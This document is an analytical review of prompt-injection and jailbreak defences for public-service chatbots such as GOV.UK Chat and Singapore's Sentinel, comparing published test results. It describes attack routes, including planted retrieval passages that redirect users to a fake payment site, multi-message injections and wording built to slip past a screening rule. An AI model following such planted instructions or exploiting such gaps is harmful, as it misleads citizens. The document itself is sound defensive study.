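GOV.UK Chat matches patterns in the raw text to detect personal data. It scans each question using regular expressions, short formulas that describe the shape of a piece of text, and rejects questions that match before they are stored. According to DSIT's record, text with an @ sign in the middle and no spaces counts as an email address, and 16 digits with no letters between them count as a card number.

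This protects the citizen's data but does nothing to stop attacks. An injection doesn't have to contain an email address or a card number, and an attacker who included one could take it out.

The check also misses a lot of personal data, because names, medical conditions and immigration histories have no fixed format. DSIT promises in its terms and conditions to filter only "certain common forms". National Insurance numbers have a fixed format, and the Government Digital Service deletes them, along with card and bank details, when people send them to its support team. The chatbot's record doesn't list National Insurance numbers among its examples, so they would be an obvious addition if the filter doesn't already cover them. Bank account numbers are harder to filter, because a pattern for eight digits would also match a date written without spaces.

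The filter will reject some sensible questions. For example, it will block a user who pastes in a suspicious email address and asks whether it belongs to the tax office. This does little harm, because the software displays the reason and the user can ask again without the address.

These patterns need the raw text as well. Translating digits into letters would hide every card and phone number from them.

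### Countermind's stricter gate

In Countermind, Schwarz proposes accepting only messages with a fixed structure. An approved app puts each message in a digital envelope with a one-time number, an expiry time (60 seconds later in his example) and a code computed with a secret key. The server recomputes the code and rejects any envelope that is altered, reused or out of date. The design also restricts which characters are allowed, essentially to the 26 letters in both cases and the ten digits.

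If that allowlist applied to the user's question, it would exclude spaces, pound signs and every non-Latin script. Schwarz is inconsistent about whether it does. He expects the gate to stop attacks that use unusual characters, but he also specifies that the allowlist covers only the envelope and that the user's text keeps all its characters, including emoji. A public chatbot would have to limit the allowlist to the envelope, which would let through disguised text inside a valid envelope. It would also let through plain injections, because the app signs whatever the user types.

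The gate can stop programs that send messages straight to the server without going through the app. That would make automated probing harder and rate limits more effective. But every citizen's phone would need to hold a key, and a skilled attacker may be able to extract one, whereas Schwarz assumes that attackers have no access to the keys. He predicts that fewer than 1% of direct injections would succeed against the full design, compared with 40% against standard guardrails, but he has not tested these predictions.

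A public service would have to issue, replace and revoke keys for a very large number of phones. Schwarz acknowledges that slow connections and wrongly set clocks would cause legitimate messages to be refused, and he expects the whole outer layer to add about 50 milliseconds to a 300-millisecond response. The delay is tolerable, but the refusals would mostly affect people with old phones or poor connections.

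The gate would also be hard to use on an ordinary website, since anyone can read a key embedded in a web page. This would matter little for GOV.UK Chat, which is available only in an app. A chatbot on an open website that adopted the gate would have to turn away everyone who couldn't or didn't want to install an app.

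## Semantic screening of the user's question

Semantic screening compares the meanings of messages rather than their characters, so it can detect a reworded attack that pattern matching misses, even when the new version shares no words with the original. It catches far more attacks than a list of known phrases does, but it also flags many more legitimate questions.

### Three ways to judge meaning

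The simplest method measures how close two embeddings are. Software converts the user's question and some reference sentences into embeddings, then calculates the cosine similarity between them. For embeddings $a$ and $b$ this is

$$sim(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. A designer only has to choose the reference sentences and a threshold. But a general-purpose embedding mostly captures a text's topic, so the screen may not distinguish a burglar's question from a burglary victim's.

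Developers train a classifier on thousands of messages labelled acceptable or unacceptable, adjusting it until its output, usually a probability, matches the labels. The classifier can learn differences that a plain similarity comparison misses, as long as the examples contain them.

Designers can also use a second language model to check the user's question against a policy written in ordinary language and return a pass or a fail. They can then change the policy just by editing the model's instructions. However, every check takes a full model call, and the attacker's text may manipulate the checking model too.

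In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) compared these methods for Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech). They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write more than two million pairs of texts, each with a description of a chatbot's job and a relevant or off-topic user message. They tested how well each method identified the off-topic messages in 17,201 pairs.

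| Method | Off-topic messages flagged | On-topic messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between embeddings | 42% | about 1% |
| Closest of six labelled examples | 63% | about 4% |
| Verdict from GPT-4o Mini | 99% | about 5% |
| Trained classifier that embeds the two texts separately | 95% | about 1% |
| Trained classifier that reads the two texts together | 99% | about 1% |

The right-hand column follows from the published precision (the share of flags that were correct) if half the pairs were off-topic.

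The trained classifiers had an advantage because GPT-4o generated both their training examples and the test. On almost 30,000 pairs generated by a different model, they flagged 90% and 94% of off-topic messages. GPT-4o Mini came close without special training for the task. It is a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably do better. The classifiers' clearest remaining advantage is speed, at about 0.03 seconds per pair.

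*Fence* (2026) reports that small language models trained for one use case outperform "simple LLM prompts", but it doesn't show how they would compare with a carefully written policy. Its developers also start from synthetic examples. They repeatedly rewrite the instructions for the model that generates the examples and use a second program to try to tell the results from real data.

### Attack tests and subject tests

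A designer can use any of these methods to run an attack test or a subject test. An attack test checks whether a message looks like an attempt to manipulate the chatbot or obtain something harmful, while a subject test checks whether the message concerns what the service is for. One test often flags a message that the other passes, as these examples for a benefits chatbot show.

| Message | Attack test | Subject test |
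|---|---|---|
| A question about a payment date | Pass | Pass |
| A benefits question that also tells the chatbot to drop its rules | Flag | Pass |
| A request for a poem about a video game | Pass | Flag |
| A request for malicious software | Flag | Flag |
| A request for help hiding savings from the benefits office | Probably pass | Pass |

The request about hiding savings should worry a benefits department most. It is on-topic and uses no tricks, so neither test is likely to stop it. The department has to rely on the answering model to refuse it or on a check of the drafted answer.

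A sample result in the documentation for Sentinel, GovTech's guardrail service, gives one text a score of 0.98 for jailbreaking but only 0.29 for being off-topic. A service that ran only the off-topic test would probably have let the text through.

Some developers mix prompt injection with ordinary misuse. *Fence* counts an attempt to get computer code out of a banking chatbot as a possible prompt injection. Unless the user also tries to override the chatbot's instructions, this is ordinary misuse, and a subject test should catch it.

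### How CivicShield scores a message

CivicShield's layer 3 relies on similarity between embeddings. For the simulation, Patil used a small general-purpose English model that turns each message into 384 numbers. The software compares the message with three centroids, each the average of the embeddings of 15 reference sentences:

- attack sentences about hacking, exploiting weaknesses, prompt injection and stealing data
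- sentences about government services
- legitimate sentences about security, such as reporting identity theft or recognising phishing

It also measures drift, which is the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between the new message and the average of the conversation so far. With $s_{att}$ for similarity to the attack centroid, $s_{gov}$ for similarity to the government-service centroid and $d$ for drift, the weighted score is

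$$\alpha = 0.25\,s_{att} + 0.40\,\max(0,\; s_{att} - s_{gov}) + 0.35\,\min(1,\; d)$$

The layer flags a message if at least one of these conditions holds:

- $s_{att} - s_{gov} > 0.20$
- $\alpha > 0.45$
- $s_{att} > 0.55$ and $s_{gov} < 0.25$
- $d > 0.35$ and $s_{att} - s_{gov} > 0.10$

If a flagged message is closer to the centroid for legitimate security talk than to the attack centroid, the software lets it pass.

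For a single message, the layer in effect only checks whether $s_{att}$ exceeds $s_{gov}$ by more than 0.20 and whether the security rule cancels the flag. Any message with $s_{att}$ above 0.55 and $s_{gov}$ below 0.25 has a gap of more than 0.30, so it already meets the gap condition. An opening message has nothing to drift from, so its drift should be zero, and in that case the weighted score can't exceed 0.45 unless the gap is above 0.20. HarmBench and JailbreakBench requests are single messages, so all of the layer's results on them depend on the gap check.

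Two invented cases show the calculation. In the first, a claimant opens a conversation by writing that somebody has hacked her benefits account and asking how to report it. In the second, an attacker asks a few harmless questions about payment dates and then asks how to get into another person's account.

| | Fraud victim | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to attack sentences | 0.48 | 0.46 |
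| Similarity to government-service sentences | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Similarity to legitimate security sentences | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Drift | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gap between attack and government similarity | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Weighted score $\alpha$ | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Result | Flag, then cancelled | Flag |

The victim's message is slightly closer to the attack sentences than the attacker's is, because she describes a crime. Her gap of 0.22 triggers a flag, but the software cancels it because 0.61 is higher than 0.48. The attacker's gap of 0.16 would have passed in an opening message, but here the drift is 0.50, so the condition that combines drift with a smaller gap triggers a flag. The attacker still gets an answer, because a single flag from layer 3 only puts the conversation under closer watch.

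The cancelling rule protects people like this claimant, but an adaptive attacker could exploit it by making a harmful request sound like security advice. Patil expects the rule not to affect the detection of real attacks, which may be true for attackers who don't know about it.

### What layer 3 flagged

Layer 3 found far more than the perimeter filter, which had flagged nothing in HarmBench or JailbreakBench.

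| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests | 416 | 70.9% |
| JailbreakBench harmful requests | 100 | 47.0% |
| Patil's imitations of HarmBench | 30 | 76.7% |
| Patil's imitations of JailbreakBench | 20 | 65.0% |
| Direct injections | 40 | 80.0% |
| Attacks in disguised text | 20 | 85.0% |
| Gradual multi-turn attacks | 70 | 77.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks that mix several methods | 20 | 70.0% |
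| XSTest prompts (all counted as safe) | 450 | 13.3% |
| JailbreakBench harmless requests | 100 | 17.0% |
| Invented government conversations | 150 | 3.3% |
| Invented single government questions | 20 | 5.0% |

The layer flagged 11.5% of the 720 scenarios that Patil counted as benign, well above the 2% to 5% he had estimated beforehand. Some of those flags may have been correct, because he treated all 450 XSTest prompts as safe, although 200 of them are unsafe prompts included for contrast. The rate on his invented government scenarios fell within his estimate. Those scenarios are closer to what citizens ask, but he wrote them himself, and his imitations of the public collections were easier for the layer than the originals.

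He credits the cancelling rule with reducing the false alarm rate (benign scenarios flagged) from 18.2% in the previous version of the simulation to 11.5%. The previous version seems to have used only scenarios he had generated, so the two rates probably come from different tests and don't isolate the rule's effect.

Layer 3 was the only layer to flag 312 of the 716 attacks (43.6%). Without it, the share of attacks flagged would have fallen from 72.9% to 29.3%, and perhaps further, since layer 4 also uses layer 3's scores. The simulation therefore largely tests layer 3's small embedding model and 45 reference sentences.

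The choice of sentences explains most of what the layer missed. JailbreakBench has ten harmful requests in each of ten categories. Layer 3 flagged all ten requests about malicious software and hacking and nine about government decision-making. It flagged only four each for fraud and disinformation, three each for physical harm and sexual content, and two each for harassment and harmful expert advice. With so few requests per category, the difference between two and four means little, but the difference between two and ten is too large to be due to chance.

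The attack sentences are about computer security, and a request to harass somebody uses none of that vocabulary. One request, for a sexist email about a colleague, had an attack similarity of 0.112. As a single message, it could have been flagged only if its similarity to government services had been below −0.088. The weak result on fraud matters most for a public service, because people have a financial motive to defraud a benefits office.

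Patil suggests adding reference sentences for the missing kinds of harm, training the embedding model on several kinds, or using a separate classifier for each. Adding sentences to the existing centroid could make the screening worse, because an average of unlike sentences isn't close to any of them. If $k$ categories pointed in completely unrelated directions, a message that perfectly matched one would have a similarity of only $1/\sqrt{k}$ to their average, which is 0.32 for ten categories. Real categories overlap, so the loss would be smaller, but a separate centroid for each category would avoid it.

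### Refusing requests because they are off-topic

About 271 of the 312 attacks that only layer 3 flagged came from HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Most requests in these collections have nothing to do with benefits, so a benefits chatbot could refuse them as off-topic without recognising that they are harmful. It would refuse the sexist email just as it would refuse a cake recipe, and nobody would have to collect reference sentences for every kind of harm.

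Patil's full design includes a test of whether a message is on a suitable subject. He writes that a benefits chatbot "should not discuss cybersecurity techniques regardless of how the request is framed". But none of the conditions in the simulation tests the subject alone, so a message that is nothing like a question about government services still passes if it is also unlike the attack sentences. The simulation therefore left out a test that might have been the most useful one for this kind of chatbot.

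GovTech's research gives some idea of how much an off-topic classifier could add. Chua and colleagues paired HarmBench requests with randomly chosen chatbot descriptions and ran two classifiers on the pairs. The classifier that embeds the two texts separately flagged 99% of the requests, and the one that processes them together flagged 83%. On JailbreakBench's harmful requests, they flagged 82% and 68% respectively. All four rates are higher than CivicShield's on the same collections, although the chatbots were not government services.

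The JailbreakBench result is odd, though, because the researchers appear to have paired the collection's harmless requests with random chatbots as well. Most of those requests would then be as off-topic as the harmful ones, and a classifier that judged only the subject should have flagged nearly everything. Judging by its precision, the better classifier flagged only about 16% of the harmless requests. It may be reacting partly to harmful content, in which case some of the 99% on HarmBench has little to do with the subject.

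A subject test also works less well when the subject is broad. Chua and colleagues recommend theirs for chatbots with a well-defined task, but GOV.UK Chat has to cover everything from tax to visas. British government guidance covers firearms certificates, controlled drugs and explosives licences, so a question can sound alarming and still be on-topic.

The drawback of a narrow subject is that the chatbot refuses borderline questions. Patil gives the example of a citizen who mentions controlled substances while asking about healthcare benefits. Somebody who writes that her partner takes all her money may seem to want relationship advice when she needs a payment sent to a different account. People in trouble often describe their situation because they don't know the name of the benefit that would help.

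If a subject test wrongly refused 1% of questions, GOV.UK Chat would have turned away about 150 of its first 15,000. At 5%, roughly the rate for GPT-4o Mini's verdicts, it would have turned away 750. New York's MyCity chatbot wrongly refused a far larger share after the city narrowed the range of questions it would answer.

The usual tests of excessive refusal don't measure this harm to claimants. Few of the harmless questions in XSTest concern public services, so a benefits chatbot could refuse nearly all of them and score very badly without denying any claimant help. A department would learn more from a few hundred real borderline questions, labelled by staff who handle such cases.

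The operator can also adjust the threshold. The off-topic classifiers return a probability, and Chua and colleagues found that services within the Singapore government typically set the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. A chatbot doesn't have to refuse every question above the threshold, and could ask the user what they are trying to do when the probability is in the uncertain middle range.

### The jailbreak check and question router in GOV.UK Chat

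GOV.UK Chat uses a language model for both kinds of test. Its attack test is the pass-or-fail jailbreak check. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, checks on user input may also cover attempts to expose the chatbot's instructions. When a verdict looks wrong, staff can rerun the check in Anthropic's testing tool and ask the model for its reasoning. That may help them improve the check's instructions, although a model's explanation doesn't always give the true cause of its answer.

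A pass-or-fail result is simple to act on, but it doesn't let the team adjust a threshold or mark a question as doubtful. The documentation describes checking the question but doesn't mention earlier messages. If the model sees only the latest message, an attack split across several harmless-looking messages could pass every check.

The question router picks a type of response to suit the user's intent, and in doing so it also checks the subject of the question. According to the Government Digital Service, the router is meant to block harmful and irrelevant questions, help users ask clearer ones, and give people a way forward when the chatbot can't do what they want.

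Those last two purposes make a routing mistake less harmful than a plain refusal. In the web pilot, some users got no answer because of how they had phrased their question, so the team let the chatbot ask for clarification. The Government Digital Service now says the chatbot answers 88% of questions within scope. The other 12% is the closest published figure to a false alarm rate, but it is only an upper limit on the router's false alarms, because some questions may have gone unanswered when the search failed to find the right guidance.

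According to DSIT's record, the team tests classification with precision and recall (the share of relevant cases found), using sets of questions with known labels. It has not published those sets, and the record includes no results for the router, so outsiders can't tell how often it turns away legitimate questions.

The attack test's better-known result is the pilots' count of 508 jailbreak attempts with no reported success. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of attacks were detected. The Government Digital Service doesn't explain how it identified the attempts, and if the count came mainly from the jailbreak check, it would leave out any attacks the check missed. Staff also reviewed conversations by hand, but in the web pilot they scored only 1,084 question-and-answer pairs out of nearly 24,000 questions.

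Earlier versions were less robust. DSIT acknowledged in November 2024 that jailbreaking had come up in internal testing, and the team strengthened the guardrails before the pilot began.

Using a large model for these checks slows answers and creates a risk of common-mode failure. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average in the pilots, and users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster ones. In October 2025, DSIT's record listed a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for routing questions, writing answers and checking them. Wording that causes this model to fail in one role may well cause it to fail in another. A small classifier from a different developer would reduce that risk and add very little delay.

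### Sentinel and the off-topic guardrail in Singapore

Singapore's government offers guardrails through a shared service, Sentinel, so that each agency doesn't have to build its own. An agency's application sends text to Sentinel and receives a score from each guardrail it has selected. GovTech's *Features & Roadmap* describes a library of in-house and third-party guardrails for both questions and answers.

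GovTech lists separate products in this library for testing attacks and subject matter. PromptGuard covers injections and jailbreaks, Off-Topic covers scope, and LionGuard covers offensive or unsafe language. LionGuard returns separate scores for harassment, sexual content, violence and several other harms, including some of the categories that CivicShield's single attack centroid handled worst. This design resembles Patil's suggestion of a classifier for each category.

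A shared service lets one specialist team improve the guardrails for every agency at once, but an attacker who finds a weakness can also try it on every agency. Agencies can still set their own thresholds, and the subject test differs between chatbots because it compares each message with the chatbot's own instructions.

GovTech's staff had used the off-topic guardrail internally since September 2024, but in May 2025 GovTech's *Sentinel* page still labelled the wider service a proof of concept. The published results for the off-topic classifiers come from synthetic pairs and public collections, so they don't show how often the guardrail refuses real questions from Singaporeans.

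### Classifiers trained to recognise attacks

Published detection rates for trained attack classifiers vary widely. Patil's comparison gives 15% for Meta's Llama Prompt Guard, 76% for a small version of Llama Guard 3 and 95.6% for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The last figure is 100% minus an attack success rate of 4.4%. Each developer or tester used different attacks, so these rates can't be used to rank the classifiers or be compared directly with CivicShield's 72.9%.

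Anthropic's result is still stronger evidence than the others, because people also spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break the classifiers, and a determined tester can adapt to a defence in a way that a fixed set of prompts can't. Like GovTech, Anthropic trained its classifiers on synthetic data, which suggests that a public body doesn't need a large archive of real attacks before it starts.

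Sentinel's PromptGuard may be Meta's classifier, since the names are almost the same and the library includes third-party products. If so, the 15% figure is a good reason for agencies to run the off-topic guardrail alongside it.

Patil cites the more general argument that attackers can exploit a small classifier that is less capable than the model it protects. The larger model may understand an obscure language or an indirect hint that the classifier doesn't. A large checking model reduces this risk, but it is slower and may share the weaknesses of the model that writes the answer.

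### Questions in other languages

Most of this evidence is about English. Patil attributes some of layer 3's misses to non-English phrasing, and Chua and colleagues warn that their classifiers may need new training data for other languages and cultures. Their results on harmful requests specific to Singapore partly support this. The classifier that had flagged 99% of HarmBench flagged 86% of the local requests, and the other dropped from 83% to 74%.

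A semantic screen that works only in English can miss attacks or refuse honest questions in other languages, depending on what it checks for. An English embedding model will probably place a question in Tamil far from all the screen's reference sentences. CivicShield's simulated layer 3, which checks for resemblance to attack sentences, would then let an attack in Tamil through. A screen that checks for resemblance to the service's subject would instead refuse honest questions from citizens who write in Tamil.

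GovTech built LionGuard partly to deal with this problem. Singaporeans often mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in one sentence, and GovTech notes that a guardrail trained on internet text may misjudge local expressions. Thian reported in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* that the second version was in use on the government's AI Guardian platform and available as an open model. GovTech's list of models also includes version 2.1, last updated in November 2025.

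However, LionGuard checks only for unsafe content, not for whether a question is on-topic. To screen questions in four languages, an agency still needs a topic check that works in all of them. The agency should measure the false alarm rate separately for each language, because an average dominated by English could hide that the check refuses most questions in Tamil.

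## Checking retrieved documents and drafted answers

Perimeter filtering and semantic screening check the user's question, but an indirect injection reaches the model through the documents the chatbot retrieves. Stopping it requires checking both those documents and the answer the chatbot drafts.

### The path of a planted instruction

Suppose a tax chatbot's index includes a public forum. Someone posts a comment there about late tax returns that includes an instruction to send readers to a fake payment site. The indexing software copies the comment and computes its embedding. Weeks later, a taxpayer asks about the penalty for filing late, the search ranks the comment among the closest passages, and the model receives it alongside the official guidance. If the model follows the instruction, the answer contains the fake site's address, and other taxpayers who ask similar questions may get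 it too.

| Stage | What happens to the planted text | Check that can act |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | An outsider gets it onto a page or into a file | Control over who can publish |
| Indexing | Software copies it into the store of passages | Exclusion of untrusted sites and document types |
| Retrieval | The search returns it for a matching question | A scan of each passage for instructions |
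| Prompt assembly | Software places it beside the guidance and the question | A label stating the passage's source and authority |
| Drafting | The model follows it or ignores it | Limits on tools and data |
| Release | The draft shows its effect | Checks of the draft against rules and sources |

The early checks are more efficient because deleting the comment from the index protects every later user, while a check at release has to succeed for every answer.

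A large index gives little protection because the search picks only the few passages closest to the user's question, and an attacker can write a passage to match a common question. Patil cites an attack, CtrlRAG, that succeeded up to 90% of the time with five malicious documents among a million. In another attack, BadRAG, ten planted passages made up 0.04% of the collection, and the search retrieved planted material 98.2% of the time.

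### Who can plant text in each source

Planting text on a government's own pages normally requires a publishing account, so the likely attackers are dishonest employees or people with stolen logins. According to DSIT, GOV.UK's publishing system sends a page to the chatbot's indexing process each time staff publish or update it. A malicious edit could therefore reach the chatbot soon after publication, but a correction could reach it just as soon after being published.

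Official pages can also contain text written by outsiders, for instance in a summary of consultation responses. GOV.UK Chat excludes some document types, which may keep out some of this text, but DSIT doesn't describe the exclusion as a defence against injection.

A partner site, such as a charity's advice pages, is only as safe as the charity's own security, and the government may not notice if the pages change. Anyone can submit a public comment. Moderators can remove obvious abuse, but a comment may also contain instructions that human reviewers can't see but a language model can read.

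An uploaded file can contain text written by someone other than the user, such as a landlord, an employer or a fraudster. The file normally affects only the user's own conversation, but that conversation may include the user's record.

### A three-layer framework for RAG chatbots

Patil's simulation included no planted documents. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested a three-layer defence against both direct and indirect injection. The layers are input screening, limits on instructions according to their source, and output checks.

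Input screening combines a list of known attack phrases with a trained classifier. It applies only to the user's question.

One defence ranks all text in the prompt by origin, with the operator's instructions first, retrieved passages second and the user's message last. Software labels each part with its origin, and the operator's instructions tell the model to refuse any instruction that conflicts with one from a higher-ranked source. A scanner also searches each retrieved passage for phrases meant to override instructions or give the model a new role, and removes or flags any passage that contains them.

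The labels work only if the model follows them. The ranking also gives retrieved text more authority than the user. That makes sense for official guidance, but it would put a stranger's forum comment above the citizen's own words. Patil's design treats both as untrusted.

The output checks look for near-copies of the system prompt, harmful content, departures from the chatbot's usual manner and signs that the model has accepted a new role. In this design, a person reviews the answer if input screening flagged the question.

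For the test, Ahmed and colleagues built a customer-support chatbot with 500 product documents and ran it on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The test set had 184 direct injections, 100 indirect ones and 224 harmless questions. The results are averages over the three models.

| Defences in use | Attack success rate | Harmless questions blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input screening | 44.2% | 5.1% |
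| Source limits | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output checks | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input screening and source limits | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Input screening and output checks | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Source limits and output checks | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, let 35.1% of attacks succeed and blocked or altered 8.4% of harmless questions. The full stack added a median of 61 milliseconds per question, which users wouldn't notice.

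The best pair of layers checks retrieved documents and drafted answers. It leaves out input screening, which cannot stop any of the 100 indirect attacks. An operator who can use only two layers should probably choose this pair, as the paper recommends. The layers also seem to stop different attacks, since the full stack's measured attack success rate was lower than the roughly 17% expected from the three single-layer results if the layers failed independently.

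However, the scoring favours the output checks. They block an answer if its similarity to the system prompt is at least 0.85, and the scorer counts a leak only at the same threshold. Both also use Llama Guard 2 to detect harmful content, so a harmful answer that it misses would pass the check and count as a failed attack. This is less worrying because the automated scores agreed well with a human's on a sample of 100 answers, but a scorer independent of the checks would have been much better.

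The full stack's false alarm rate (harmless questions blocked or altered) is hard to believe because it is lower than the rate for input screening alone, and adding a layer that can only block or alter more questions shouldn't reduce the rate. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the source limits removing injections before the output checks run, but harmless questions contain no injections to remove. The difference from input screening alone is less than one question in 224 and could be noise. The difference from the last pair is about six questions, so a department should plan for a rate nearer 7%.

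The data also has problems. The described sources add up to 2,240 attacks, but the paper's total for training, validation and testing is 2,840. Many attacks are paraphrases of others, and the paper doesn't state whether all versions of an attack were kept in the same set. If they weren't, the classifier trained on near-copies of the test attacks.

Thirty-two attacks succeeded even though the attackers didn't adapt to the defences. Twelve used new wording that the classifier missed. Eight came from documents that contained a mild suggestion rather than an explicit order, such as an FAQ entry ending with a remark about how to answer. A planted sentence that gives the wrong tax deadline would be even harder for the scanner to detect, because it contains no instruction.

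The test supports checking documents and answers as well as questions. The 11.3% figure is probably too low for a determined attacker. However, the models tested are small or from 2024, and a current model might resist more attacks on its own.

### Following untrusted text through the model

Taint tracking marks text from untrusted sources and anything derived from that text. Marked text needs an extra check before it reaches a sink, meaning a place where it can do harm, such as the user's screen or a tool call. Patil includes taint tracking in layer 3 of CivicShield but didn't simulate it.

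The technique comes from conventional software, where a program can follow a value as it moves through memory. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which also reports no test, proposes wrapping each piece of text in a container that keeps its label when the program cuts or joins the text. Tracking becomes difficult once the text enters a language model, because the model writes new text that has no labels.

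Marking everything the model writes would not distinguish risky answers from safe ones in GOV.UK Chat, because every answer derives from a user's question and retrieved passages, both of which Patil marks as untrusted. Every answer would therefore need the extra check. Marking would be more useful in a chatbot that mixes sources. An answer based only on official guidance could go out after the usual check, while a tool call influenced by an uploaded letter might need the citizen's confirmation.

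The alternative is to work out which passages influenced the output. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, identify three reasons why this is hard:

- The model may paraphrase, summarise or translate the planted text, so that no phrase from the original survives.
- The text may change what the model does without appearing in the output. For example, a planted passage could lead a benefits chatbot to leave out an exception, and the answer would contain none of the attacker's words.
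- The model may store the text in memory and use it days later, in a session whose records don't mention the original source.

The NeuroTaint tool handles paraphrase by comparing meanings as well as words. To detect hidden influence, it replaces the suspect text with neutral text and tests whether the model would still have taken the same action. It also stores labels alongside saved memories so that the labels survive between sessions.

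NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928 on 400 scenarios. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. FIDES, an earlier method based on labels and known paths between tools, scored 0.522. Cai and colleagues built the scenarios around the three difficulties their tool addresses, so the gap may be smaller on other scenarios.

NeuroTaint analyses logs after the fact, so it can't block a bad answer. A government could still use this kind of analysis to find the page that caused a bad answer and remove that page from the index.

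### The answer guardrails in GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat makes a further call to a language model to check every draft, whatever its sources, and doesn't try to trace what influenced it. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* lists personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric among the things the check looks for. The model returns either a pass or the numbers of the rules the draft broke, and software converts the numbers into names.

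A check for personal data is needed at this stage because the data can come from the guidance as well as from the user. The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* from the Government Digital Service (GDS) states that GOV.UK publishes various kinds of personal data. DSIT says the answer guardrails will "very likely" catch any personal data that gets through the earlier filters. A language model is better suited to this check than a list of patterns, because the answer may be a helpline number, which looks the same as a private one.

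The team decided to add the check after red-team testers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, exposed problems that the team doubted better instructions to the model would fix. The July 2024 decision record, GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024), compares three options. A separate call for each rule would be transparent and flexible, and each rule could use a different model, but this would be slower, cost more and use up more of the service's permitted calls. A single call covering all the rules would avoid those problems, but its long prompt would be harder to understand and more likely to fail. A model trained specially for the job could be accurate, but would need many examples and repeated retraining.

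The team chose the single call, using GPT-4o, because it had shown good accuracy in tests and the team needed something ready for the live pilot. According to the record, the first version would ignore the order and relative importance of the rules. Because the team dropped the specially trained model, it would also have no evidence on whether that model was better.

In the record, the main concern is false alarms (acceptable answers that are blocked), because they would make the chatbot less useful. The record describes the risk that some inappropriate answers might get through as acceptable because the pilot was closed. That reason no longer applies because the chatbot is now open to all users of the app. GDS doesn't appear to have published how often the answer check makes either kind of error.

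In April 2026, the documentation still described one combined check on the answer and a separate jailbreak check on the question. The model is now from Anthropic and runs on Amazon's Bedrock platform, so the OpenAI call limits that favoured a single call in 2024 no longer apply. Separate checks on the answer could run at the same time and add little delay, though they would still cost more. GDS could test whether separate checks catch more problems by running both versions on the same stored answers.

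### Fluent answers that are wrong

An output check can catch harm that the question gave no sign of, such as the effects of a planted document, personal data from a source page or an offensive reply to an innocent question. It can also stop a jailbreak that got past the question screen, if the resulting answer is recognisably bad.

A wrong answer about tax usually doesn't look wrong. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), published by Britain's Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), describes a test of the live service in May 2026. The testers asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot said it would not, but the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. The question was legitimate and the answer was polite, on-topic and free of personal data, so there was no reason for the question checks or a check for tone and banned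 content to stop it.

Another tester asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension would have to repay the winter fuel payment. The chatbot began with a confident "No", which is right only if the person's total taxable income is no more than £35,000, and it mentioned that threshold only later. LITRG found lower accuracy on tax than the 90% that GDS reports across all topics, but its sample was much smaller.

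To catch these mistakes, the checking software splits the draft into claims, finds the retrieved passage that should support each one, and uses a model to check whether it does. This should reveal the error about the gifted house if the search fetched the rule on market value. For the pension, the software would also have to detect that the opening "No" depends on income the user hadn't mentioned.

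GDS calls this quality groundedness and measures it when testing new versions. Its published descriptions of the live guardrails cover advice, language, tone and quality, but don't include a check of each draft against the passages it draws on. Patil's survey of security products lists such checks for Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure and NeMo Guardrails.

Checking an answer against its source can't detect errors in the source. If an attacker plants a false deadline in the index and the model repeats it accurately, the answer matches its source and passes the check. The main protection is control over who can publish, though a second model with access to different sources might also expose the error.

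### Showing an answer before the check is complete

GOV.UK Chat has an average delay of 10.7 seconds. Many commercial chatbots hide such delays by streaming, which displays the answer while the model is still writing it. Streaming tested well with users, but the Government Digital Service said in March 2026 that adding it would require redesigning some of the guardrails. When the team described the app's design in August, it mentioned a loading state while the chatbot generates a response, but did not mention streaming.

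The current guardrail needs the complete draft, so it can't approve the first sentence while the model is writing the third. Checking the text after it appears is too late, because software cannot recall text it has already released (Frost, 2026, *Withholding the Completing Chunk*). Developers have tried several compromises.

| Method | When the user sees text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | After the full draft passes | The longest wait |
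| Hold each sentence | After that sentence passes | No knowledge of later sentences |
| Check each token (a word or part of one) | Almost at once | Very little context and many checks |
| Display first, check behind | At once | Harmful text can appear before the check finishes |

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds each sentence in a buffer and checks it while the model writes the next one. The average test answer had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Stopping the model during every check would add 576 milliseconds per answer. Checking while the model writes adds only 36, as long as each piece takes longer to write than to check.

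At 40 tokens a second, such an answer takes four seconds to write. If the system checks the whole answer before showing it, the user waits slightly more than four seconds to see anything. With SentGuard's buffer, the first piece appears after about 0.3 seconds. The saving for GOV.UK Chat would be smaller than this suggests, because it must route the question and search the guidance before writing.

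On average across five test collections, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks every token, averaged about 70% and 9% on the same collections. But a flag on the second sentence comes after the user has seen the first. *FreoStream* (2026) identifies the underlying problem that any check during writing must be made without the rest of the answer.

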